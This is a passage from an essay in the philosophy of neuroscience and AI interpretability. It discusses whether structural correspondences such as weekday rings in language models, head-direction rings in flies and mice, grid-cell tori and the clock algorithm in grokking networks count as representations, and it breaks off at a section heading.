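If all four hold, then *V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) represents that *H* holds between the two corresponding things. For example, one place cell's readiness to activate another represents that their places are close together. The cells' own links to places serve as anchors, but Shea thinks that a new cell with no such link could still come to represent a place through its connections to the other cells. Place cells are therefore a working example of the mixed theory of anchors and structure.

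The second and third conditions exclude most of the correspondences that make resemblance so easy to find. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. The Survey of India was still a great achievement, because it produced maps on which people could easily see distances that matched the distances that mattered to the colonial government.

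Shea adds that *V* must exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise, any two states that a look-up table handled in the same way would count as related, and the table would create its own structure. The same restriction rules out Nirshberg and Shapiro's key for reading scrambled states.

### Structure that goes unused

An orderly and useful arrangement can still fail these conditions. A honeybee's dance tells other bees the direction of nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. This helps the bees, because a slightly wrong dance sends them in roughly the right direction. But a bee that follows a dance does not compare it with other dances, so Shea denies that the relations between dances represent anything. Shea calls such a set of signs "organised" and distinguishes it from a structural representation, whose parts the system uses together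 in a single piece of behaviour.

The weekday ring could be organised in this sense. A model that slightly misplaced Tuesday's activation might then answer as if the day were Monday or Wednesday, which is a smaller error than answering as if it were Friday. This would be a benefit of the ring's order, but it would not show that the model uses the relations between the points on the ring.

The parts can be active at different times. Cummins describes a toy car that steers by a card with a winding slot cut in it. As the car moves forward, its wheels drive a pin along the slot, and the pin's sideways position turns the front wheels. If the slot matches the track, the car gets through. The card works because distances along it correspond to distances along the track, so the pin's next position depends on where it was before and how far the car has gone. Shea says that a car with the same card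 would not be exploiting this correspondence if it instead detected its location afresh at every moment and set the pin accordingly.

This comparison suggests checking whether a network answers calendar questions by moving round the ring, like Cummins's car, or by looking the answers up, which is more like the car that keeps detecting its location.

### Two tests for networks

Williams divides the question of whether a system exploits a structural resemblance into two parts. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relation itself. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its task when the internal structure matches the external one more closely.

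Shea's neurons of slightly different hue fail the first test, because nothing in the brain responds to the difference. A harder case is the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so that their layout resembles a map. Artiga notes that this layout might exist only because it saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, moving the cells while preserving their connections would not affect vision, because nothing in the brain uses the distances between them.

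Williams finds suggestive evidence of causal sensitivity in a study of language models by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model named a country's capital, certain layers added a particular vector to the activation. The researchers extracted the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in other contexts, where it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The same vector worked for many countries, as one would expect if the model met Shea's requirement of systematic sensitivity. However, adding it had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only raised the right capital's ranking without changing the answer.

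For success relevance, Williams cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues on two other language models. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed each activation towards or away from the position that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, and pushing it closer helped a little.

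Together, the two tests give four questions to ask about any supposed structural representation. The table applies them to the rat and to Chen and colleagues' experiment.

| Question | Rat planning a route | Language model naming a city's country |
|---|---|---|
| Which relation? | How readily one place cell activates another | Relative position along two directions read by a probe |
| Which process reads it? | A comparison of firing sequences (hypothetical) | Unknown |
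| For which task? | Reaching food by a short route | Completing a sentence with the right country |
| Which domain does it match? | Distances between places | Geography, with no rival tested |

The last row gives one of Williams's own reservations, that the activations might be useful because they match patterns in how people write about places. To test this, researchers would have to improve the match with geography and the match with those patterns separately, and see which improvement helps the model more. Williams also objects that the models were trained only to predict text, so geographic accuracy is the wrong measure of their success.

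The experiment in the first row has a further problem. Moving Tokyo's activation changes its distance from Osaka's, but it also disrupts any process that simply recognises Tokyo. The experiment therefore shows that the positions matter, but not that the distances between them do.

### What an intervention can show

Suppose researchers scramble the order of the weekday ring at one layer, and the model still answers calendar questions correctly. The model may not use the order, or it may have read the days at an earlier layer or kept a second copy of them in other dimensions of the residual stream. The edit may also have been too small to matter. A failed intervention is evidence only against the use of that relation at that layer and for that task. The evidence is stronger if the researchers can show that the edit changed the information that later processing uses.

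If the answers change, later processing must be sensitive to something that the researchers altered. Random damage would also lower performance, so a specific wrong answer that they predicted in advance is more informative. Even that answer may not show that the model uses the relation between the days. If moving Tuesday's activation to Wednesday's position makes the model answer as if the day were Wednesday, seven separate detectors, one for each day, could explain the result as well as a ring could.

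Researchers can test whether a system uses the relation between points by changing that relation while leaving each point's own connections intact, as in Artiga's imagined experiment on crickets. They can also check whether one operation has the same effect all the way round the ring. For example, a rotation found using only Monday and Tuesday might also advance the answer by one day from Thursday and from Sunday. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a causal account of what it is for a system to implement a computation, and argues that generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful setting for such questions. The ring fits this view, because a table of separate answers gives no reason to expect the rotation to work for untested days.

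Shea's rule of thumb for identifying the domain is to ask which correspondence, if it became more exact, would most increase the chance of success. In one of Shea's examples, people learned to turn one cartoon bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its legs and neck. Distances between their patterns of brain activity matched differences in both lengths together. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped them somewhat, but a closer match with both lengths would have helped more, so the pair is the better candidate for the content. Shea warns that the rule may sometimes give no clear answer. It could hardly distinguish the days of the week from the remainders on division by seven, since any change that improved one match would improve the other.

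### Error, and a map of the wrong city

On this account, past successes fix the content, so a mismatch now can count as an error. If someone puts a new wall in the rat's maze, two of its place cells may still activate each other strongly even though the walk between their places has become long. The rat then takes a poor route because it misrepresents the distance. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* describes two ways a structure can fit its target badly. One element can stand for several things, like a dot on a map that marks both Paris and Rome, or the elements can have the wrong relation to each other, as on a map that puts Rome north of Paris. A weekday ring would have the first fault if Monday and Tuesday shared a point, and the second if they had swapped places.

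A harder test is a map that resembles the wrong city better than the right one. For example, a delivery robot might learn a street plan from feedback on its trips around Madison. The plan is rough but gets the robot to most addresses. By coincidence, it fits Waterbury, where the robot has never been, better than it fits Madison. The example uses a learned plan because the makers of a paper map could settle which city it represents by intending it to be a map of Madison.

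On Shea's account, this is a poor plan of Madison rather than a good plan of Waterbury, even though it resembles Waterbury more closely, because only Madison's streets help to explain the deliveries that shaped the plan. Shea makes the same point about the rat. Even if the links between place cells matched differences in light intensity more closely than they matched distances, they would still represent distances, because light could explain the rat's success only through its correlation with location.

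Closeness of fit still matters, but less. Once it is clear that the links represent distances, many slightly different scales remain possible. Shea prefers the scale whose accuracy on past occasions best matches how often the behaviour succeeded, and accepts that several scales may do equally well, which leaves the content indeterminate between them.

But Shea's account does not allow unlimited error. If the robot's plan had never helped it reach an address, there would be no success for the plan's structure to explain, and the structure would not represent Madison even badly. If a network had an alphabetical ring from the start and always failed at calendar questions, Cummins would call the ring an accurate representation with the wrong target, but on Shea's account its order would represent nothing. If a network had learned to use a calendar ring and someone then scrambled the ring's order,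 the new order would misrepresent the week. This difference seems right, since only the second network ever had an ability that scrambling could damage.

### Does content explain anything?

One worry is that only a vehicle's physical shape, and not its content, affects what the system does. As Facchin explains, defenders of structural representation reply that shape and content largely overlap. A vehicle's shape determines what it represents, so changing the shape changes the content, and therefore the system's chances of success. For example, a traveller whose map puts Rome north of Paris is more likely to get lost.

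This reply is too quick, because an intervention that changes shape and content together can't show which of them made the difference. The imagined eight-day week separates them, because it keeps the vehicle the same and changes only how often the answers are right. Content therefore has an explanatory role on Shea's account, where it is meant to explain success and failure.

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that even success can be explained without content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument and tries to answer it. For Egan, a complete explanation of a cognitive ability gives the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and the things in the world that its states normally vary with. She considers content a "gloss" that scientists add for their readers. For example, they might say that a state represents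 faces even though it varies just as well with two dots above a curved line.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be more than a gloss. First, scientists must identify states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. Second, a natural relation must determine the content. Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions. Shea's account is well placed to meet the second, since neither the sensitivities of later processing nor a history of feedback depends on what scientists find convenient to say.

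Still, Egan could accept every answer in the table and treat the correspondence as a fact about the environment, without calling it content. Shea argues that speaking of representation picks out patterns that are otherwise hard to see. The rat reaches the same food from many starting points and by many routes. A description limited to sensory signals and muscle commands would make these look like a long list of separate abilities.

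Artiga agrees that correspondences help to explain success, but doubts that they explain why anything counts as a clear case of representation, because simple detectors depend on correspondences too. The rat's map also has a component that is sensitive to relations, probably supports several different operations, and works offline, without being driven by current input. Perhaps these features, rather than its structural correspondence, make it a clear case. The features also do not reliably occur together. For example, a body clock can keep time for days without input from the environment, though it may be no more than a detector of the time of day.

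Sensitivity and offline use can't replace the correspondence, however. A rat with random links between its place cells could be just as sensitive to those links and run through just as many sequences before setting off, but it would still get lost. This again shows that the correspondence explains success, which Artiga grants. The objection seems sound as a point about what makes something a representation. But it leaves Shea's theory of content largely unaffected, because Shea also lets states get their content from correlations and does not need structure to be what distinguishes true representations.

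John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue, as Sprevak and Fallon report, that neuroscientists can often explain and predict just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator" as by calling it a representation. They think the case for representation should depend on such things as how higher-level operations "consume" the state. Shea's condition of systematic sensitivity is a similar requirement, and Chen and colleagues' experiment does not meet it, because the process that reads the positions is unknown. The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes much closer, since researchers found the attention head that compares the character count with the line width. Networks are easier to study in this respect than brains, because researchers can record and change every activation.

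A last objection is that content now varies with the task one chooses. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard the news and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. The structure that explains a model's success may differ with the task. In Jacqueline Harding's account of representation in language models, researchers may stipulate the task, so content depends partly on their interests. Williams follows Shea in holding that the model's training history determines the task.

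That makes the task a fact about the system, though a system may have more than one task. Shea allows that the three stabilising processes can give rise to different task functions. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres acquires a task function through learning, although pressing the lever doesn't help it survive and natural selection would not favour it. A network that first learns to predict text and then learns from people's ratings of its answers could likewise acquire a different task function at each stage, and the same ring might help with both.

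## Head-direction cells and grid cells

Researchers understand the ring formed by head-direction cells in animal brains much better than the weekday ring. Each of these neurons fires most when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is standing. One cell might fire most when the animal faces north, and another when it faces north-east. If we arrange the cells by direction, they form a ring in which the cells active at any moment are next to one another. Neuroscientists call this patch of activity a bump, and it moves round the ring as the animal turns.

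Each position of the bump corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the points for all headings form a closed curve. This curve is a feature manifold in the same sense as those in language models. Experimenters can easily measure heading and can remove each source of information about it in turn, so this system is well suited to studying which parts of a ring determine its content.

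### How a ring attractor works

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a network returns after a small disturbance. In a ring attractor, as Langdon, Genkin and Engel describe it in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (2023), the set is a ring. The model works as follows:

1. Each cell excites the cells with similar preferred directions and inhibits the rest.
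2. If one group of cells becomes slightly more active than the others, it strengthens itself and silences its competitors. A single bump forms, and it sustains itself when the input stops.
3. The wiring is the same all the way round, so the bump is equally stable at every position.
4. When the animal turns, "rotation cells" for that direction of turn become active. Each takes input from one part of the ring and excites the part next to it, which pushes the bump round.
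5. Cells that respond to landmarks excite the part of the ring linked to the current view, and so pull a misplaced bump back.

*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* credits the idea to Skaggs and co-authors (1995) and Zhang (1996). Skaggs and co-authors proposed the rotation cells, along with connections from visual cells that strengthen with experience. Zhang worked out the mathematics. Let *u*(θ, *t*) be the input to cells that prefer direction θ, *f*(*u*) their firing rate, *W* the strength of a connection as a function of the angle between two cells, and τ the cells' response time. Then

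τ ∂*u*/∂*t* = −*u* + *W* ∗ *f*(*u*),

where ∗ adds up the contributions from the whole ring. A resting bump *U* satisfies *U* = *W* ∗ *f*(*U*), and so does every rotated copy of it. Zhang then made the connections lopsided by adding γ*W*′, where *W*′ is the slope of *W*. This adds γ*U*′ to the right-hand side, and the bump slides round at speed γ/τ without changing shape. If γ is proportional to how fast the head is turning, the bump's position adds up all the turns. This is called path integration, and any error in γ accumulates.

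### The fly's ring

In the fruit fly, the ring is a physical structure in the centre of the brain called the ellipsoid body. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball inside a curved screen. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on the screen turned too. They measured calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in the 16 wedges of the ellipsoid body.

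With one bright stripe on the screen, each of 15 flies typically had a single bump, about 82 degrees wide, that moved round the ring with the stripe. Two other results suggest that the bump represented the fly's heading rather than the stripe's place in its visual field. A map of visual features should become wider or more complicated in a more complicated scene, but in nine flies a scene with several features still produced one bump of almost the same width. In 11 flies that walked in complete darkness, a single bump still formed and followed their turns. When the flies stood still in the dark, the bump kept its place, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. If it had faded, it usually reappeared in the expected wedges once the fly moved again.

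Seelig and Jayaraman then put landmarks and movement in conflict. They suddenly shifted the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, and over 50 shifts in six flies the bump generally moved to match. They also changed how far the scene turned for a given turn of the ball, and the bump nearly always followed the scene. The imaging was too slow to show whether the bump represented the fly's present heading or the one it was about to have.

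Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, moved the bump by making the ring's neurons sensitive to light and aiming a laser at one part of the ring. This created a second bump, and as it grew, the old one faded and disappeared. When the laser stopped, the new bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually through neighbouring positions. If the ring were a set of separate detectors that merely competed, the bump could jump to distant places at random, so the gradual drift is good evidence that connections between neighbours shape the bump's movement. Further tests favoured narrow excitation and broad inhibition, as in the model.

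*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) identified neurons that respond both to heading and to turns in one direction. The connections from these neurons to the ring would shift the bump in darkness. Langdon and colleagues report that later maps of the fly's wiring confirmed the lopsided connections that the model requires. However, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that two reconstructions of this circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, and that the differences break circuit models trained on them.

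### The ring in mice

Mammals have head-direction cells in many brain regions, but these are not known to be physically arranged in a ring, so researchers have to look for the ring in the cells' activity. In one study, researchers recorded cells in the anterodorsal thalamus of seven mice while the mice foraged and slept. They treated the activity in each tenth of a second as a point and tested the cloud of points for holes. They found one ring, fitted a closed curve to it, and labelled each point by its distance along the curve.

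This procedure used no information about which way the mice were facing. The angles it recovered still closely matched the measured head angles, once the researchers had chosen a starting point and a direction around the curve. Equal distances along the curve also corresponded to equal turns of the head. The recovered angles explained the cells' firing better than the measured angles did, possibly because the ring sometimes represented a heading other than the mouse's actual one.

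In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the ring had almost the same shape as in waking, but the position on it wandered at random. In non-REM sleep, the ring spread into a cone as the overall level of activity rose and fell. The ring therefore does not depend on visual input or actual turning, which is strong evidence that the brain generates it. The recordings could not show whether the thalamus does so alone.

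There is much less evidence from intervention in mammals than in flies. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* notes that before its experiments, nobody had tested a continuous attractor in a mammal by perturbing its neurons directly. The wiring may also differ between species. Flies have three linked rings of neurons, two of which receive opposing turning signals. Zebrafish seemed to have only one ring, but BCCN Munich's *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish* (2026) presents a network with several.

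### What each part contributes to the content

*Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* identifies the same three elements in all models of this kind: a ring of neurons that holds a bump of activity, turning signals that move the bump, and landmarks that anchor it. Each element removes a different ambiguity in what the bump represents.

The ring determines which headings are close together. Rotating or reflecting it preserves that closeness, as with the seven weekday points, though a smooth ring has infinitely many rotations. Because of these symmetries, the mouse researchers had to choose a starting point and a direction.

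Turning signals exclude the reflections. Right turns activate one group of rotation cells and left turns the other, so the direction in which the bump moves around the ring depends on which way the animal turns. The signals also help to set the scale, because they determine how far the bump moves for a given turn. The updating rule helps determine which angle the ring represents, since an animal that climbs a wall or tilts its head has more than one angle to track. *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space* (2026) finds that the cells combine rotations about the vertical with rotations about the head's own axis. With this rule, a one-dimensional ring can relate the head's direction to the horizontal without accumulating errors as the animal moves in three dimensions.

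Several mappings from bump position to heading remain possible, each a rotation of the others, and landmarks determine which one holds. In Seelig and Jayaraman's experiments, the angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly. It occasionally changed between trials with the same fly, but seldom within a trial. Two flies facing the same way can therefore have bumps in different wedges without either misrepresenting its heading. A wedge's content depends on how wedges are currently paired with headings in that particular fly.

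Flies learn this pairing. Abbott (2021) presented results showing that stimulating the ring while a fly sees a scene can rewrite the link between scene and bump, and even reverse its direction. A reversed link conflicts with the turning signals, because a right turn then moves the bump one way in the light and the other way in the dark. What the ring represents in such a fly may be indeterminate until either the link or the turning signals override the other.

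Once established, a head-direction cell's preferred direction can last. *Months long stability of the head direction system* describes 388 recording sessions with five mice, each returned to the same surroundings over several weeks. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that the cells' preferred directions hardly changed, unlike the preferences of other cells involved in navigation.

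### Drift in the dark

Suppose a fly faces a stripe, the light goes out, and the fly turns 90 degrees to the right. If the bump moves only 70 degrees, it ends up where it should be after a 70-degree turn, so it misrepresents the fly's heading by 20 degrees. Seelig and Jayaraman saw errors of this kind accumulate in the dark, although some may have occurred because walking on a ball is awkward.

The size of the drift is the change in the offset between bump and heading. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* measures it in 15 flies with a bright cue, a faint cue and no light. For short periods in which the fly is hardly turning, it fits

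mean squared change = 2*Dt* + 2σ²,

where *t* is the time elapsed, *D* measures how fast the bump wanders, and σ² is the noise in each reading of its position. If *D* were 0.01 square radians per second, to take a made-up value, the typical drift after 30 seconds would be √0.6 radians, or about 44 degrees.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that a drifting bump misrepresents the fly's heading, rather than acquiring a new pairing with headings and staying correct throughout. The second reading is possible because the offset also differs from one fly to another, and that difference is not an error. But when Seelig and Jayaraman shifted the stripe, the bump moved back towards its old offset from the stripe, so the old pairing was still in force. Behaviour also suffers when the bump drifts. When researchers made rats' head-direction cells unstable in the dark by inhibiting a region of the brainstem,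 without affecting how the rats moved, the rats made errors of direction on their way home, and the size of these errors was consistent with the instability of the cells.

This evidence also bears on Shea's conditions, since a closer match between bump and heading explains a more successful journey. The match can explain this only if the fly's brain uses the bump. Two teams, cited in *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026), reported in 2024 on how the fly's brain combines its heading with a goal to produce a steering signal. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that disrupting the circuit that stabilises the bump impaired flies' memory for direction in a different way from disrupting the circuit that updates it. The head-direction system thus satisfies the conditions better than any network example so far. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, moving the bump had little effect on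 the flies' behaviour, so heading may not influence steering in every situation.

Some of Seelig and Jayaraman's flies walked on the ball in the dark without having seen a visual scene there. No landmark there had linked their bumps to directions, so it is hard to say that a bump represented the wrong heading at the start. But if the fly then turned 90 degrees and the bump moved only 70, the bump misrepresented the turn, whatever its starting position represented. Ring structure and turning signals are therefore enough to represent changes in heading, and landmarks are needed only to represent the heading itself.

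Experiments on flying flies also show that the ring can stay intact when its updating largely stops. Kim and colleagues found that a bump persisted in the dark but seldom followed the turns of a tethered fly in flight, perhaps because tethering removes the normal feedback from the fly's balance organs. The review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026) describes bumps that partly follow a scene, jump or become unstable when vision and movement disagree.

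### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells, found in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, respond to location. A single grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Langdon and colleagues explain that the patterns of all the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift in position.

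If a rat walks along one axis of the pattern, the module's activity changes and returns to its initial state after one spacing. The same happens along a second axis, at 60 degrees to the first. We can write any position on the floor as *a***u** + *b***v**, where **u** and **v** are steps of one spacing along the two axes. The module's state depends only on the fractional parts of *a* and *b*. These two parts cycle independently, so the states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Joining each side of a rhombus to the opposite side also makes a torus.

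Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in the grid-cell activity of three rats. They recorded from hundreds of grid cells at once while the rats foraged in a square arena 1.5 metres wide, ran on a wheel-shaped track, and slept. They placed a ball around each point of the recorded activity, enlarged the balls together, and noted which holes lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. In the arena, the activity of all six modules had these features, and they lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

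The track distorted the regular pattern of firing on the floor but left the torus intact, and cells kept nearly the same positions on it. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. It may have been missing in the other cases because there were too few cells or because cell types were mixed, since selecting one type recovered the torus in one of those cases.

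It is less certain how much this reveals about the underlying circuit. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* reports that attractors with different geometries can produce similar grid patterns. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reports that rhythms in the cells' firing also affect the torus. Shifting spikes at random by about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but larger shifts could destroy the torus in the recorded activity while leaving the grid pattern on the floor largely intact.

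Grid-cell activity also has to be anchored to the environment. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in the grid-cell activity of head-fixed mice that ran on a wheel to move along a virtual track. Changing the contrast of the scene or the gain between wheel and track altered how the torus aligned with the track, and sometimes the alignment shifted without any such change. The torus stayed the same, much as the fly's ring does when its offset changes.

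### How several modules single out one place

The floor of a room is not a torus, because a rat that walks off one edge does not reappear at the opposite one. A module's structure matches the floor only over a patch about one spacing across. As *Hexagons all the way down* explains, the module's activity repeats in every such patch, so it can indicate where the rat is within a patch but not which patch the rat is in.

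Modules with different spacings can do this together. For example, a corridor 10.5 metres long can be divided into 105 steps of 10 cm, numbered from 0 to 104. Three modules with spacings of 30, 50 and 70 cm then record the step number's remainder on division by 3, 5 and 7 respectively. If the rat is at step 52, the remainders are 1, 2 and 3. The table shows how each module narrows down the possibilities.

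| Modules read | Steps that fit | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1, 4, 7, … , 103 | 35 |
| 30 and 50 cm | 7, 22, 37, 52, 67, 82, 97 | 7 |
| 30, 50 and 70 cm | 52 | 1 |

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a single answer because no two of 3, 5 and 7 share a common factor. For remainders *a*, *b* and *c*, the step is the remainder when 70*a* + 21*b* + 15*c* is divided by 105. Remainders of 1, 2 and 3 give a sum of 157, so the step is 52. Together, the three modules distinguish 105 steps with only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 states.

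However, a small error in one module can cause a large error in the combined answer. If the 70 cm module slips by one step, from remainder 3 to 4, the combined answer moves from step 52 to step 67, an error of 1.5 metres. A rat in a six-metre corridor could detect this slip, because step 67 would be beyond the end. Real modules work in two dimensions, with continuous positions and spacings that are not exact multiples of 10 cm, so the brain's computation can only resemble this example.

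*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) shows how ring attractors could implement such a code. Its model has several rings with different numbers of stable positions, and all of them receive the same movement signal. One step forward changes remainders 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4, which together represent step 53. In general, moving the bumps and then reading the combined position gives the same result as reading the position first and then adding the movement. It is not yet known whether rats use their modules this way. Langdon and colleagues mention only as one possibility that the tori provide a combined code for place cells to read.

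### Many places or one remainder?

Suppose the 30 cm module is in the state for remainder 1. That state might represent a disjunction of places (the rat is at step 1 or 4 or 7 and so on) or a single remainder (the rat is one step past a multiple of three). These contents are accurate in the same situations, so we could not tell which one the state represents from any record of the module's successes and failures. Mathematicians sometimes define a remainder as the set of numbers that leave it. If a content is just the set of situations in which a state is accurate, then these are two descriptions of one determinate content.

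The disjunction is also less troublesome than the frog's "fly or bee", because the module can still be wrong. A module in state 1 when the rat is at step 5 is wrong on either reading. The only slips that don't count as errors are those of a whole number of spacings, which leave the module's state unchanged.

The readings differ if content must also reflect how the system works. One reason to favour the disjunction is that a rat's goals, such as food, are at places rather than remainders. Another is that a process that combined the modules could work as the table does, by keeping the places that fit every module. A third is that only the spacing of the rat's own grid unites steps 1, 4 and 7 of the corridor. Heading is different because turns of 90 and 450 degrees leave an animal facing the same way, so a heading is a single condition in the world even though it is a remainder of total turning.

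The remainder reading explains updating better than the disjunctive reading does. When the rat moves forward, one operation takes the module from state 1 to state 2. On the disjunctive reading, that operation changes all 35 alternatives together, and it is unexplained why they always change in step. Lengthening the corridor would also add places to the list, even though nothing in the rat's brain had changed. A structural correspondence also has to map each vehicle to one thing. No such mapping exists from the torus to the whole floor, but each point of the torus can map to one pair of remainders, with neighbouring points mapped to neighbouring pairs.

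Gardner and colleagues found that, in five of the six modules, position on the torus generally predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's position on the floor did. This seems weaker evidence about content than it first appears, because the researchers worked out the position on the torus from the cells' activity. The result shows that the torus describes the vehicles well, which is compatible with either content.

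Richmond gives a deflationary answer in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*. Richmond holds that scientists who call neural activity a representation are projecting the structure of one domain onto another, which helps them model how the brain's parts interact. An engineer who describes a circuit as 1s and 0s does the same. On this view, researchers could say that a module represents remainders when they study how it updates, and that it represents places when they study how the rat finds food, without asking which is the real content.

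That is sensible advice for modelling, but Shea's conditions give some reason to prefer the remainder. The uniform update is part of the mechanism, and it would explain success in any room. The modules would then jointly represent a single place, if some process combines them. The disjunction would be the better candidate if the process that reads the modules treated each one as a list of familiar places, with a separately learned response to each place.

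### How far the comparison with trained networks goes

The artificial networks most similar to these systems are recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another over time. Langdon and colleagues describe recurrent networks trained to track position from movement. These networks developed responses like those of head-direction cells and grid cells, although nobody had arranged their units in a ring or torus. The connections of any one unit looked disorderly, but when researchers sorted the units by their responses and averaged over many of them, they found local excitation and broad inhibition, as in the hand-built models.

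A language model's weekday ring has the same geometry as the head-direction ring, but the ring alone doesn't show that it has the same dynamics. A head-direction bump persists after its input stops, and the network pulls it back if something pushes it off the ring. A language model computes its activation for "Monday" from the text in front of it, and the fact that such activations form a ring is no evidence that the model would correct a displaced one. The brain's activity also moves through every heading as the animal turns, including headings between the preferred directions of its cells. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* argues that even a handful of neurons can hold such continuous values accurately. A model that reads "Monday" and then "Tuesday" doesn't pass through the values between them in a comparable way.

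Anchoring also differs. The fly has to link its ring to each new scene and can revise the link within minutes. A trained model's weights already link the word "Monday" to a region of activation space, and this link is the same at the start of every conversation. The fly's arbitrary offset corresponds most closely to the orientation of the ring in activation space, which can differ between two separately trained models even when both represent the days of the week correctly.

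The question about remainders carries over most directly to language models, some of which appear to encode numbers on circles with several different periods. It should be easier to answer there, because researchers can change the position on one circle, leave the others alone, and see whether the model's answer changes by one step or by many. In a rat, they would first have to find the cells that read the modules.

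## Clock arithmetic in small trained networks

Researchers can follow a circle of remainders through a whole computation in small networks that learn clock arithmetic. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 10 plus 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Modular addition works the same way but can use any whole number, called the modulus, in place of 12.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Each number had its own token, so the networks never received digits. They quickly memorised the part they were trained on. Sometimes, long afterwards, they also began to answer the rest correctly, which Power and colleagues called grokking.

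In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network computes its answers. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo the prime 113. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

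### The clock algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. The embedding, the first set of weights, gives each number *n* a point on a circle, (cos *wn*, sin *wn*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency.
2. Attention and the neurons combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for their sum. They use the identities cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
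3. The output weights score each candidate answer *c* by how close its angle is to that of the sum: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*. The values of cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the scores from circles of several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

No step calculates a remainder. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so 113 and 0 share a point.

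For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 6 have the same positions as Monday to Sunday on the evenly spaced weekday circle. The point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975), and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.98. These are the coordinates of the point for 2. The table shows each candidate's score at frequencies 1 and 3.

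| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

Wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one at one frequency score lower at the other. Combining frequencies matters much more when the modulus is large. With a single circle of 113 numbers, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. Nanda and colleagues' network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

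Nothing about the task favours these five frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one dominates. The proof is for a simplified network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the result does not hold for every set-up, because a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

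### What the circles mirror

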